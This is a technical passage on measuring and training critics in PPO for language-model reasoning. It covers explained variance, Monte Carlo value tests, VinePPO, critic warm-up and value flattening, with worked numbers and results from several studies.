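For the easy and hard prompts, the variance of the true values, $S$, is 0.16 and the variance of the outcome noise, $N$, is 0.09. A perfect critic therefore has an explained variance of 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A critic with an error variance of 0.04 scores 0.48, and one with an error variance of 0.20 scores −0.16. More outcome noise moves the score towards zero but can't change its sign. The score is negative only when the critic's error variance is greater than $S$.

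Pan and colleagues tested whether poor critics harm the policy. When they trained a model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, while gradients were large and the success rate was unsteady. They then added random noise to the predictions of a fully trained critic for FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid with holes in it. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew and collapsed when its standard deviation reached 10. That last test was extreme, since typical values were around 0.5, but the experiment shows that critic noise can harm the policy.

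Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO, uses the critic's predictions as the baseline when explained variance is positive and the average reward of the batch otherwise. On all four tasks they tried, it scored higher than both PPO and a method that always used the average. They also tried switching at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. However, the theory describes explained variance over unlimited data, and they give no bound on the error of an estimate from one batch. All the tokens in a response share one outcome, so a batch of 16 long responses contains only 16 independent results.

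### When a high figure misleads

The choice of target matters because, if $\lambda$ is below 1, the targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions, and a critic can match such targets without predicting the outcomes.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 at every token of a 1,000-token response that fails, and 0.1 at every token of a 1,000-token response that succeeds. Measured against the actual rewards, explained variance is −2.24. If the targets are instead $\lambda$-returns with $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has little effect on the target of any token more than about 90 places from the end, so almost all of the targets are close to the critic's own predictions. Measured against these targets, explained variance is 0.95.

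In Qi and colleagues' training at $\lambda = 0.99$, explained variance against the bootstrapped targets quickly approached 1 while the policy remained unstable. Code should therefore compute explained variance against full returns, even when the policy's advantages use a lower $\lambda$.

The measurement should also use predictions made before the critic trained on the responses being evaluated. After training, the critic may have memorised which responses succeeded, and its errors are then no longer independent of the outcome noise. Using held-out responses avoids this problem. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to use tools and reports that explained variance on held-out responses rose during PPO from 0.52 to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

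Even when explained variance is computed this carefully, it can be high for a critic that is useless for credit assignment. Suppose a critic distinguishes the easy prompts from the hard ones and predicts 0.9 or 0.1 at every token of the response. It scores 0.64 over the whole batch, but it gives a brilliant step and a fatal mistake the same value, so its predictions can't show which tokens earned the reward. Averaging the rewards of several responses to each prompt would provide much the same baseline without a critic. Pan and colleagues compute explained variance separately for each prompt, so recognising difficulty doesn't raise the score, and this critic would score 0.

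### The Monte Carlo test

A more demanding test compares the critic with the true value of individual prefixes. The tester stops a response partway through, lets the same policy finish it many times, and averages the rewards. This average is the Monte Carlo value. With $K$ independent continuations and a 0/1 reward, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Continuations | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Approximate 95% margin at p = 0.5 |
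|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | ±0.35 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | ±0.17 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 | ±0.06 |

Eight continuations are enough to distinguish a hopeless prefix from a promising one, but not for much more. Halving the standard error takes four times as many. Changes in value are even harder to measure because the estimates before and after a step are both uncertain. With 256 continuations for each estimate, the standard error of the difference is up to 0.044, so a real change of 0.05 is hard to distinguish from noise.

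The noise also makes the critic look worse than it is. A perfect critic would have an average squared error of 0.031 at $p = 0.5$ when compared with a reference made from eight continuations. The tester can estimate this amount and subtract it from the measured error.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reduces the work somewhat by varying the number of continuations per prefix. It starts with 128 and adds 64 at a time until the 95 per cent margin of error is at most 0.04 or the total reaches 256. Only prefixes with success rates below about 5 per cent or above about 95 per cent can stop at 128. The test set has 64 responses with 19 intermediate prefixes each, so checking one critic takes between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations. This is practical for an occasional study but far too slow for routine logging.

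### VinePPO's test of PPO critics

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, used the Monte Carlo test to check whether PPO's critics assign credit. They trained two models from 2024, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), on grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder high-school competition problems from MATH. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

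The critics did well on the usual measure, explained variance, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues computed it against Monte Carlo values instead of single outcomes, so outcome noise hardly lowered it.

They then split each response into reasoning steps and finished the response 256 times from each step. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, they found four problems:

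- **Bias.** The critic often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to prefixes that almost always did.
- **Accuracy.** Early in training, few of its predictions were within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value. The share rose gradually to 65 per cent.
- **Position.** Its errors grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, which lets the critic rely on memory, while later steps are more varied.
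- **Ranking.** They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, and for most of training the critic was close to chance.

The last result shows how explained variance could be so high. Differences between problems can account for most of the variation in value, and a critic can learn those differences without learning to compare two continuations of the same partial solution.

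Most steps barely change the chance of success, which weakens the ranking test. When five options are nearly equal, noise in the reference values partly determines which one counts as best. But averaging the outcomes of a few continuations identified the best step far more often than the critic did, so there were detectable differences between the options.

### Replacing the critic with Monte Carlo values

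Kazemnejad and colleagues' alternative, VinePPO, drops the critic and estimates values by Monte Carlo during training. A language model can restart from any prefix by processing the text again, whereas a robot can't easily return to the middle of an earlier movement. At the start of each reasoning step, VinePPO samples $K$ continuations, nine by default, and averages their rewards to estimate the value. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it, plus any reward. The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations.

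One of the paper's examples defines $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$, and asks for $g(4)$. The model should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. It writes a plan to compute $f(4)$ instead, and that step gets an advantage of −0.6. The later steps carry out the wrong plan correctly and get an advantage of 0. A single outcome score for the whole response could not distinguish the mistaken step from the later ones.

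The estimates are unbiased for any $K$, but with nine continuations the standard error can be as high as 0.17 for each value and 0.24 for the difference between two values. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe neither step as a meaningful mistake or insight, and sampling noise could explain both numbers.

VinePPO's values, each the average outcome of nine continuations, were within 0.05 of the 256-sample reference 70 to 90 per cent of the time throughout training. This measure favours Monte Carlo values when the true value is near 0 or 1. If a prefix can't lead to a correct answer, for example, nine continuations give exactly 0, while a critic has to learn to output something close to 0. But when the true value is 0.5, an average of nine outcomes can never fall within 0.05 of it, because the average must be a multiple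 of one ninth. The high agreement therefore suggests that most prefixes were already close to certain success or failure.

### Cost and results

The extra sampling made each training step slower:

| Model, trained on MATH | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps to reach PPO's best accuracy | Reduction in time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
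| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures agree for the larger model, since 2.8 × 312/583 is about 1.5, but the same calculation for the smaller model gives 1.9 instead of 3.0. Step times may have varied during training, in which case the averages would not represent the early steps well. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of GPU memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser require.

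VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy on both datasets with both models, ahead of PPO and several critic-free methods, and its lead was larger on MATH. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved the smaller model's accuracy. It also shortened total training time, because the better updates more than offset the slower steps.

Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO's other settings and attribute VinePPO's improvement to more accurate values, but these may not explain the whole gain because the two methods also use their values differently. PPO ran at $\lambda = 1$, the best setting in their search, so every advantage contained the noise of that response's final outcome, which even a perfect critic would not have removed. VinePPO compares the values before and after each step and uses the actual outcome only at the end.

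The PPO recipe may also have made the critic less accurate. Its published formula for the value loss averages over the tokens in each response first, and if the code does the same, short responses have too much influence on the critic. It also lists a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, while most later recipes train the critic at 2 to 15 times the policy's rate. These details make it harder to conclude that critics in general can't rank steps.

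The responses were also short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If a response has $n$ equally long steps and the continuations bring it to about the same total length, VinePPO generates extra text equal to roughly $K(n+1)/2$ responses, or about 50 for ten steps and 450 for a hundred. The measured slowdown was only two to five times because generating many continuations in parallel is efficient, but the extra computation would be much harder to manage for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

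### Tests on newer models

Later tests found much the same weakness. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* checked critics for Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Its analysis splits the critic's error in each response into two parts. Let $q_t$ be the true value at position $t$, $v_t$ the critic's prediction, and $\bar q$ and $\bar v$ their averages over the $m$ positions tested:

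$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_t (v_t-q_t)^2 = (\bar v-\bar q)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_t\big[(v_t-\bar v)-(q_t-\bar q)\big]^2$$

The critic's mean squared error on a response combines the error in the response's average value with the error in how the value changes within the response. If the true values at three points are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 and the critic predicts 0.5 at each, the first error contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.06.

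As PPO training went on, the critics became better at distinguishing correct responses from wrong ones, but their predictions varied less within each response and often failed to reflect large changes in the Monte Carlo values. A simple check for this is to count how often the critic's value moves in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, built a benchmark for state values that covers mathematics, science, general questions and programming. They kept problems that the policy solved between 10 and 80 per cent of the time, stopped its responses at random points, and estimated the value at each point from 20 continuations. A method's score is the average absolute difference between its estimates and these reference values.

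For the PPO test they froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and trained only the critic, so the critic didn't have to keep up with a changing policy. On about 5,000 prefixes from number-heavy mathematics problems, they compared it with the average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt:

| Estimate | Average error, λ = 0.95 | Average error, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on unseen prompts | 0.169 | 0.161 |
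| Critic on its own training data | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Average of 40 responses (no λ) | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The critic was as accurate overall as the group average, and its individual predictions were also close to that average. Predicting the difficulty of a new prompt about as well as 40 sampled responses is still useful when a training run can sample only one response per prompt. But the critic is supposed to improve on the group average once it has processed part of the answer, and here it barely improved on it.

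Estimating each reference value from twenty continuations leaves a standard error of up to 0.11, so the measured errors are all somewhat too high. The comparison between methods is more reliable because every method is measured against the same reference values.

### Numca and Hista

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to get better value estimates from responses already sampled during training. Numca uses the numbers in a solution as milestones. If several responses to a problem have produced the same set of numbers so far, it treats them as being in the same state and averages their final rewards. Hista uses the policy's hidden states to measure how similar prefixes are. For each prefix, it finds the nearest ones among responses to the same prompt and averages their final rewards, giving closer prefixes more weight. Neither method trains a critic or samples extra continuations.

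They compared the methods using a 3-billion-parameter policy. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Number-heavy mathematics | General mathematics | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 40 responses | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
| PPO critic on its own training data | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
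| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two fresh continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| Three fresh continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

Numca helps mainly where there are many numbers to match. Hista beats the critic in all five areas, but sampling three fresh continuations from each prefix beats every other method.

More accurate values led to only modest improvements in the trained policies. Adding Hista to DAPO raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5 base models by 0.5 to 1.6 points across five sizes, but lowered the score of Qwen3-1.7B by 0.4 points. A lower error on the benchmark is therefore good evidence of better value estimates but weak evidence of how much the policy will improve.

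### What each measure detects

Only the first four measures below are cheap enough to record at every training step.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss | Exploding predictions and other sudden failures | Whether a change comes from the critic or from outcome noise |
| Explained variance against full returns | Whether the critic removes more noise than a constant baseline | Constant errors, and poor credit assignment within a response |
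| Explained variance against bootstrapped targets | How closely the critic fits its training targets | Errors about actual outcomes |
| Calibration | Predictions that are too high or too low on average | A critic that predicts the overall average everywhere |
| Average error against Monte Carlo values | Inaccurate values at individual prefixes | Small errors, unless there are hundreds of continuations per prefix |
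| Error split within and between responses | Whether the critic follows changes during a response | Changes between the positions tested |
| Ranking of candidate next steps | Whether the critic can tell better steps from worse ones | The size of its errors, and differences between nearly equal steps |

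## Starting the critic before the policy moves

A critic's predictions are usually worst at the start of a run, when bad updates can do the most damage to the policy. Critic warm-up, also called value pretraining, trains the critic before the policy starts to change. How much this helps depends a lot on the critic's initial weights, and a reward model is an awkward starting point.

### Why a reward model makes a biased critic

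Reward-model training uses only the score on the last token of a response and doesn't directly constrain the outputs at earlier positions. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier prefixes tend to get lower scores, which they explain by saying that an unfinished answer looks like a poor one. Used as a critic, such a model predicts rising values along a response even when the chance of success stays the same.

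If a verifier gives +1 or −1 and the policy has an even chance of success throughout the response, every exact value is 0 and no token should get credit. A critic copied from a reward model might give the values below to a five-token response. The other columns use $\lambda = 0.95$ and average over correct and incorrect outcomes.

| Token | Critic's value | Average residual | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
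| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own run, and argue that the policy comes to favour early tokens and so writes shorter responses. This explanation is incomplete, because if every possible first token gets the same extra 0.74, the extra cancels out of the average gradient like any other baseline error. Responses get shorter because the error differs between tokens that end the answer and tokens that continue it.

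Suppose the critic assigns the current prefix a value of −0.8. The policy can answer immediately, or it can reason for another 100 tokens while the critic's values rise steadily to 0. Either way, it is right half the time, for an average reward of 0. Answering immediately therefore has an average advantage of 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. Continuing to reason has an average advantage of only 0.16, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ the estimate depends mostly on the critic's values over the next few dozen tokens, and their weighted average is about −0.64. Both advantages are positive, but training reinforces the short answer much more strongly. At $\lambda = 1$ both advantages would be 0.8, so the critic's bias favours short answers in this way only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

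Stiennon and colleagues also initialized their critic from a reward model, and their policy wrote good summaries. But the summaries were short, and the policy had no long chain of thought that it could lose during training.

### Value pretraining in VC-PPO

Yuan and colleagues, at ByteDance, first fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a few dozen examples that put reasoning before the answer. They then trained it on past AIME problems and some artificial hard ones, and tested it on the two most recent years of the exam. When they ran plain PPO with a critic copied from a reward model and $\lambda$ at 0.95, responses shrank soon after training began and the AIME score fell with them. The reward could hardly have caused this, because the verifier checked only the final answer and there was no KL penalty.

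VC-PPO pretrains the critic and gives it full-return targets. The comparison below includes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline. All runs used a context of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME, single attempt | AIME, at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 66.7 |
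| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 |

With a pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed. At a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO scored 48.8 on AIME against 38.9 for GRPO. VC-PPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on GPQA and Codeforces, so the advantage was specific to mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

The table is weaker evidence for pretraining than it looks. Yuan and colleagues write that they removed each component in turn, but they give no result for VC-PPO without pretraining. The closest comparison is between PPO and the version without decoupled GAE, which scores 23.8 points higher. But that version probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, since its scores nearly match the $\lambda = 1$ run in the sweep. If so, both pretraining and $\lambda$ changed, and raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes the bias towards short answers even without pretraining.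 *VAPO*'s fall from 60 to 11 without pretraining is cleaner evidence, since only one component changed.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the length of pretraining, and compared the policies after 100 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Test | 50 pretraining steps | 100 pretraining steps | 150 pretraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, at least one success in 32 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
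| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps improved every score. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic starts to overfit after 100, but only the single-attempt AIME score supports this, with a five-point drop between 100 and 150. The other three scores barely change over that range, so the drop could easily be noise.

### The two stages of the value loss

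During the critic's pretraining, the value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues call the fast stage range alignment and compare it to the ordinary short warm-up in other reinforcement learning work. They call the slow stage knowledge injection, in which the critic learns which tokens are more advantageous.

A simple calculation illustrates the first stage. If rewards of +1 and −1 are equally common and the critic predicts −2 everywhere, the average loss, defined as half the squared error, is 2.5. Moving every prediction to 0 cuts the loss to 0.5, although the critic still assigns good and bad responses the same value. Explained variance stays at 0 because constant errors don't affect it. The loss can fall further only if the critic predicts different values for different prefixes.

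Starting a new value head with smaller random weights avoids much of this stage. Shen and colleagues, who also use rewards of +1 and −1, tried several standard deviations for these weights. A standard deviation of 0.01 gave an average loss of 0.72 over the first 20 steps. A much smaller one, 1/(hidden size + 1), gave 0.45, close to the loss of a critic that predicts 0 everywhere. The final losses were nearly the same, at 0.24 and 0.21.

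The name "knowledge injection" is a guess about what the critic learns while the loss falls slowly. The critic could be learning to judge individual steps, learning which problems are hard, or memorising the responses. The better scores after 100 steps show that the extra training was useful, but not which of these the critic learned.

### How to warm up a critic

A basic warm-up looks like this:

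1. Freeze the policy and sample responses to the training prompts. The value of each prefix now stays the same throughout, so the critic has a fixed target.
2. Train the critic on the observed returns, which means $\lambda = 1$. Bootstrapped targets would feed the critic's bad early predictions back to it.
3. Measure explained variance on held-out responses from time to time, and stop when it no longer rises.
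4. Save the critic. Other runs that start from the same policy and use the same reward can load it too.
5. Start updating the policy, and keep training the critic on every new batch.

Yuan and colleagues stop pretraining the critic when the value loss and explained variance both reach "sufficiently low values". "Low" must be a mistake for explained variance, since a better critic has a higher one. Checking the critic on held-out responses also guards against the overfitting they worried about.

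The amount of warm-up varies widely. *Le Critique* used 20 steps, mainly to keep the amount of sampling comparable with a run without a critic, and suggests that longer pretraining would be worthwhile if several runs shared the pretrained critic. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 35-billion-parameter critic on 1.13 million responses and a 397-billion-parameter one on 1.85 million.

Pretraining the critic also requires choosing which policy's responses to use. Among Shen and colleagues' samples of more than 24,000 tokens, only 5.0 per cent of those from the initial policy were correct, against 61.8 per cent from the policy after 1,600 training steps. A critic that sees only the initial policy's responses could therefore learn to predict that long reasoning will fail, even though the policy later succeeds with it much more often. Shen and colleagues compared such a critic with one pretrained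 on responses from policies of different strengths. The second critic had higher explained variance early in training, though the gap narrowed as both kept learning. The policy trained with it finished with an average score of 80.78, against 79.86 for the other. Its pretraining data also contained almost ten times as many tokens, so the gain may come as much from quantity as from variety. In principle, a stronger policy's responses are also not quite the right data, because the critic should predict how the current policy would finish a response.

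*Knowing When to Ask* gives a reason to choose warm-up data carefully even when it all comes from one model. Its critic shares a backbone with the policy, and its warm-up set mixes four kinds of outcome to help the critic separate what the model knows from what it doesn't. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.043 with this mixture, 0.137 with randomly chosen data and 0.238 with no warm-up. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct answers was about 9 percentage points lower without warm-up. Early critic gradients had damaged the shared backbone, and later policy training had to undo the damage.

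### T1's cold start

*T1* trains a 122-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, with more than 300 tool calls on the longest ones. An early run started from the base model, without warming up the critic, and used about 14,600 tasks with rewards of 0 or 1. The critic's explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. If 10 per cent of attempts succeeded, a value of −33.6 would mean the critic's errors had a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is larger than the gap between the two possible rewards.

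The later production run started with a trained critic. Its explained variance never went negative, and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

Unusually, T1's policy trained alongside the critic during the warm-up, for one pass through the same 14,600 tasks. Tencent's team then kept the critic and discarded the policy. The paper calls the trained critic the early run's "lasting contribution", so the warm-up seems to have been that disappointing first run. The production run loaded only the critic's weights, without the optimiser's running averages, and needed two batches to recalibrate the critic.

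Warm-up isn't the only reason for the difference between −33.6 and 0.86. The production run also had different tasks, a different starting policy and a different reward, equal to the number of passed tests divided by 20. That reward may be easier to predict, because a critic could explain a good share of the variance just by estimating how many tests a task has. The median task has four tests, so its reward can't exceed 0.2, while a task with 20 tests can reach 1. The same differences make it impossible to say how much warm-up contributed to the final agent, which solved 64.0 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 49.4 per cent before reinforcement learning and a peak of 47.2 per cent in the early run.

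### Why a better critic can leave reward flat

In T1's trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate made the critic's explained variance turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. This looks odd if a bad critic is as harmful as the VC-PPO results suggest.

Part of the answer is that T1 uses $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's errors add noise but can't create the bias that shortened responses in Yuan and colleagues' PPO run. A better critic can still speed up learning by removing noise, but only if noise is what limits the policy's improvement.

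*T1* suggests that improving the critic helps little when nearly every attempt at a hard task scores zero. The reward then contains almost no information about partial progress, and predicting the zeros more accurately doesn't add any. The team therefore looked at the tasks and the reward instead of tuning the critic further.

Large batches can also hide the benefit. In Wei and colleagues' approximation with $\lambda = 1$, halving the noise level $\nu$ from 100 to 50 raises the expected cosine between the batch gradient and the true gradient from 0.37 to 0.49 for a batch of 16 responses, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 for a batch of 1,024.

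Noise did matter in Pan and colleagues' experiments, which also used $\lambda = 1$. Training the critic alone for 200 steps made the policy learn faster and more steadily on both Sokoban and FrozenLake. Using the batch's average reward as the baseline for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake also made learning faster and steadier, and it took less compute. During those steps, the critic could learn without affecting the policy.

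### Replacing warm-up with a group baseline

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used in training the open GLM-5.2 model. The method samples one response per prompt, so it depends heavily on the critic. The researchers call the critic's cold start a major bottleneck and say that pretraining the critic at large scale is essential, but they don't report a run without this pretraining.

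Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, come close to providing one. They reproduced the method with a 4-billion-parameter model and a critic that started from the policy's weights, with only 10 steps of warm-up. When policy updates began, explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool. It reached zero at around steps 30 and 36. On AIME problems, the table shows how far this version was ahead of GRPO or behind it, in percentage points:

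| Task | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −9.9 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | −6.0 | +1.4 |

Bai and colleagues blame the cold critic for the slow start. The timing fits this explanation in the runs with the Python tool, where training accuracy lagged from the first steps. It fits less well in the runs without the tool, where accuracy fell behind only after about step 50. The critic's explained variance was already positive by then, so something else must have contributed.

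Their alternative needs no separate warm-up. At first the policy learns from GRPO's group-based advantages, with eight responses per prompt. The critic trains at the same time on each reward minus its group's average, so it can't lower its loss just by recognising easy prompts. The policy switches to the critic's advantages once the critic has, for 10 steps in a row, explained more than 20 per cent of the variance in these differences and ranked correct responses above wrong ones more than 65 per cent of the time. The switch comes no earlier than step 60 and no later than step 150.

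At step 100, this method was 17.3 points ahead of the cold-started version on mathematics and 6.8 ahead with the tool. By step 500, those leads had shrunk to 5.1 and 1.4. At step 100, it was also 7.4 points ahead of GRPO on mathematics. This is surprising because its policy had used the same kind of advantages as GRPO for at least the first 60 steps. Chance or other differences between the runs may explain some of the early lead.

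### When warm-up is likely to matter

Qi and colleagues found no benefit from warm-up in their small test on 1,460 problems, though they give no figures. Several features of that test made warm-up less necessary. The starting recipe used $\lambda = 1$, so critic errors couldn't bias the policy. The critic's learning rate was 10 times the policy's. Training ran for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses, or about 1,050 attempts per problem on average, so a few dozen poor iterations at the start made little difference. In their larger experiments, Qi and colleagues still trained the critic alone for the first 15 iterations.

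Warm-up matters most when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the critic starts from a reward model, because the critic's early errors then push the policy consistently in the wrong direction. A shared backbone is another strong reason to warm up the critic, since its first gradients can damage the policy directly. Yuan and colleagues add that a few bad updates do more harm to a stronger starting policy, because they can destroy reasoning patterns learned in earlier training.

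With a separate critic, a small initial head and $\lambda = 1$, the main drawback of skipping warm-up is a noisy early phase, which matters more in a short run. T1 reached its best checkpoint at step 110, at about an hour per step, so thirty steps with a harmful critic would have taken up more than a quarter of that time.

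## When value estimates stay flat within a response

Warm-up gives the critic better initial predictions, but more training doesn't necessarily teach it which steps of a response matter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, give an example from a trigonometry problem. The policy correctly writes that $\sin^2 x = 0$ when $a = 0$, then falsely claims that the only solution is $x = 0$. Across that claim, the Monte Carlo value, the share of fresh continuations that succeed, falls by 0.992, from near-certain success to near-certain failure. The PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* found the same weakness in its tests and calls it value flattening.

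Wang and colleagues measured how often the critic correctly predicts whether the value rises or falls. At five checkpoints of a PPO run with Qwen3-8B-Base, they sampled 512 responses and made Monte Carlo estimates of the value at nine points in each, using 128 continuations per point. The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo estimate 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, where guessing would score 50. This measure counts a change of 0.01 as much as one of 0.99, and noise in the small changes moves any critic's score towards 50, but can't easily push it below 50.

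Critics with this fault can still distinguish good responses from bad ones. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) compared prefixes from successful and failed responses. Near the end of the responses, a PPO critic gave the successful prefix the higher value about 78 per cent of the time, but the correlation between local changes in its value estimates and those in Monte Carlo estimates was near zero. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem outside text, in a simulated trading game with a known solution. Its PPO critics separated good states from bad ones but couldn't reliably rank two nearby actions from the same state.

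### One outcome for every token

With $\lambda = 1$ and a single final reward $R$, every token in a response has the same value target. Write $v_t$ for the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ for the average prediction over the response. The deviations $v_t - \bar v$ add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes and the average squared error splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar v-R)^2}_{\text{outcome error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

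Suppose a critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7 at the four tokens of a response that succeeds. The average prediction is 0.525, so the outcome error is 0.2256 and the spread is 0.0219, which add up to the full loss of 0.2475. Predicting 0.525 at all four tokens would reduce the loss to 0.2256. If the response had failed, flattening the predictions would have reduced the loss by the same 0.0219. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* therefore describes the spread as an implicit variance penalty.

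The name is a little misleading, because the loss is still a sum of separate squared errors, and each is minimized in expectation by predicting its prefix's true value. With unlimited data, the best critic is the true value function, even if that function jumps sharply from one prefix to the next.

A two-prefix example shows how this fits with the penalty. Suppose a policy has an even chance of success at the prompt, and its first step settles the outcome. The true values are 0.5 and then 1 in a successful response, or 0.5 and then 0 in a failed one. The losses are the same in both cases:

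| Critic's predictions | Outcome error | Spread | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 at both prefixes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The actual outcome at both prefixes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true values do better than a constant 0.5 because moving towards the outcome reduces the outcome error more than it increases the spread. The last row would do even better, but no critic can achieve it when the data contain both a success and a failure from the same prompt, because a critic can make only one prediction for that prompt.

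In a finite batch, however, two responses to one prompt soon diverge, and each later prefix appears in only one response. A large critic can then memorise that response's outcome and predict it at every later token. These constant predictions minimise the training loss after the responses diverge, so flat value estimates come from limited data and imperfect optimisation, not from the objective.

DeepMind met the same problem when it built AlphaGo. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a value network learned to predict the winner from a board position. A network trained on complete games memorised their results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a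 separate game, and the error became 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data. Doing this with a language model would require generating a whole response for each value target.

Memorisation can't fully explain flat value estimates in language models, because critics also give flat estimates on responses they have never trained on. The critic probably also learns features that stay constant through a response, such as how hard the prompt is. Training on a single response pushes every prediction in it towards the same outcome, so the critic can learn how values should differ between steps only from differences across many responses.

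### Neighbouring tokens and similar gradients

The other proposed cause is that adjacent prefixes share all but one token, so their hidden states are often very similar. The value head's gradient at a token is the prediction error times the hidden state, so neighbouring tokens with similar errors produce nearly the same gradient. If two hidden states have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.99, a gradient step on the head that uses only one token and raises its value by 0.10 also raises the other token's value by 0.099.

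Measurements in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* support this. Gradients from tokens in the same response stayed closely aligned throughout training, though less so for tokens farther apart. A measure of how evenly an update moves the predictions in a response, which equals 1 when they all move by the same amount, also stayed high. Thousands of supervised tokens therefore give the critic much less varied information than their number suggests. The critic may still be able to learn a jump in value, since a false claim can change the hidden state considerably.

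The researchers also trained critics on FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game where the true values are easier to obtain, to test for flattening. When they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. This fits their claim that larger state spaces make flattening worse. But with the same training, the critic also gets less experience of each square on a larger grid, so the test doesn't separate the two proposed causes from undertraining.

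### Training the critic on three positions

Their fix, SP3O, doesn't change the policy update or the value targets. It applies the value loss only at the points 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through each response, and also at 95 per cent in responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still outputs a value at every token.

Two Qwen3 base models were trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On seven mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.57% accuracy with SP3O and 37.60% with PPO, while the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.51% with SP3O and 48.50% with PPO. On six tests of general reasoning, SP3O's average was higher than PPO's by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 2.0 points for the larger one. GRPO, which has no critic, scored below SP3O on all four averages.

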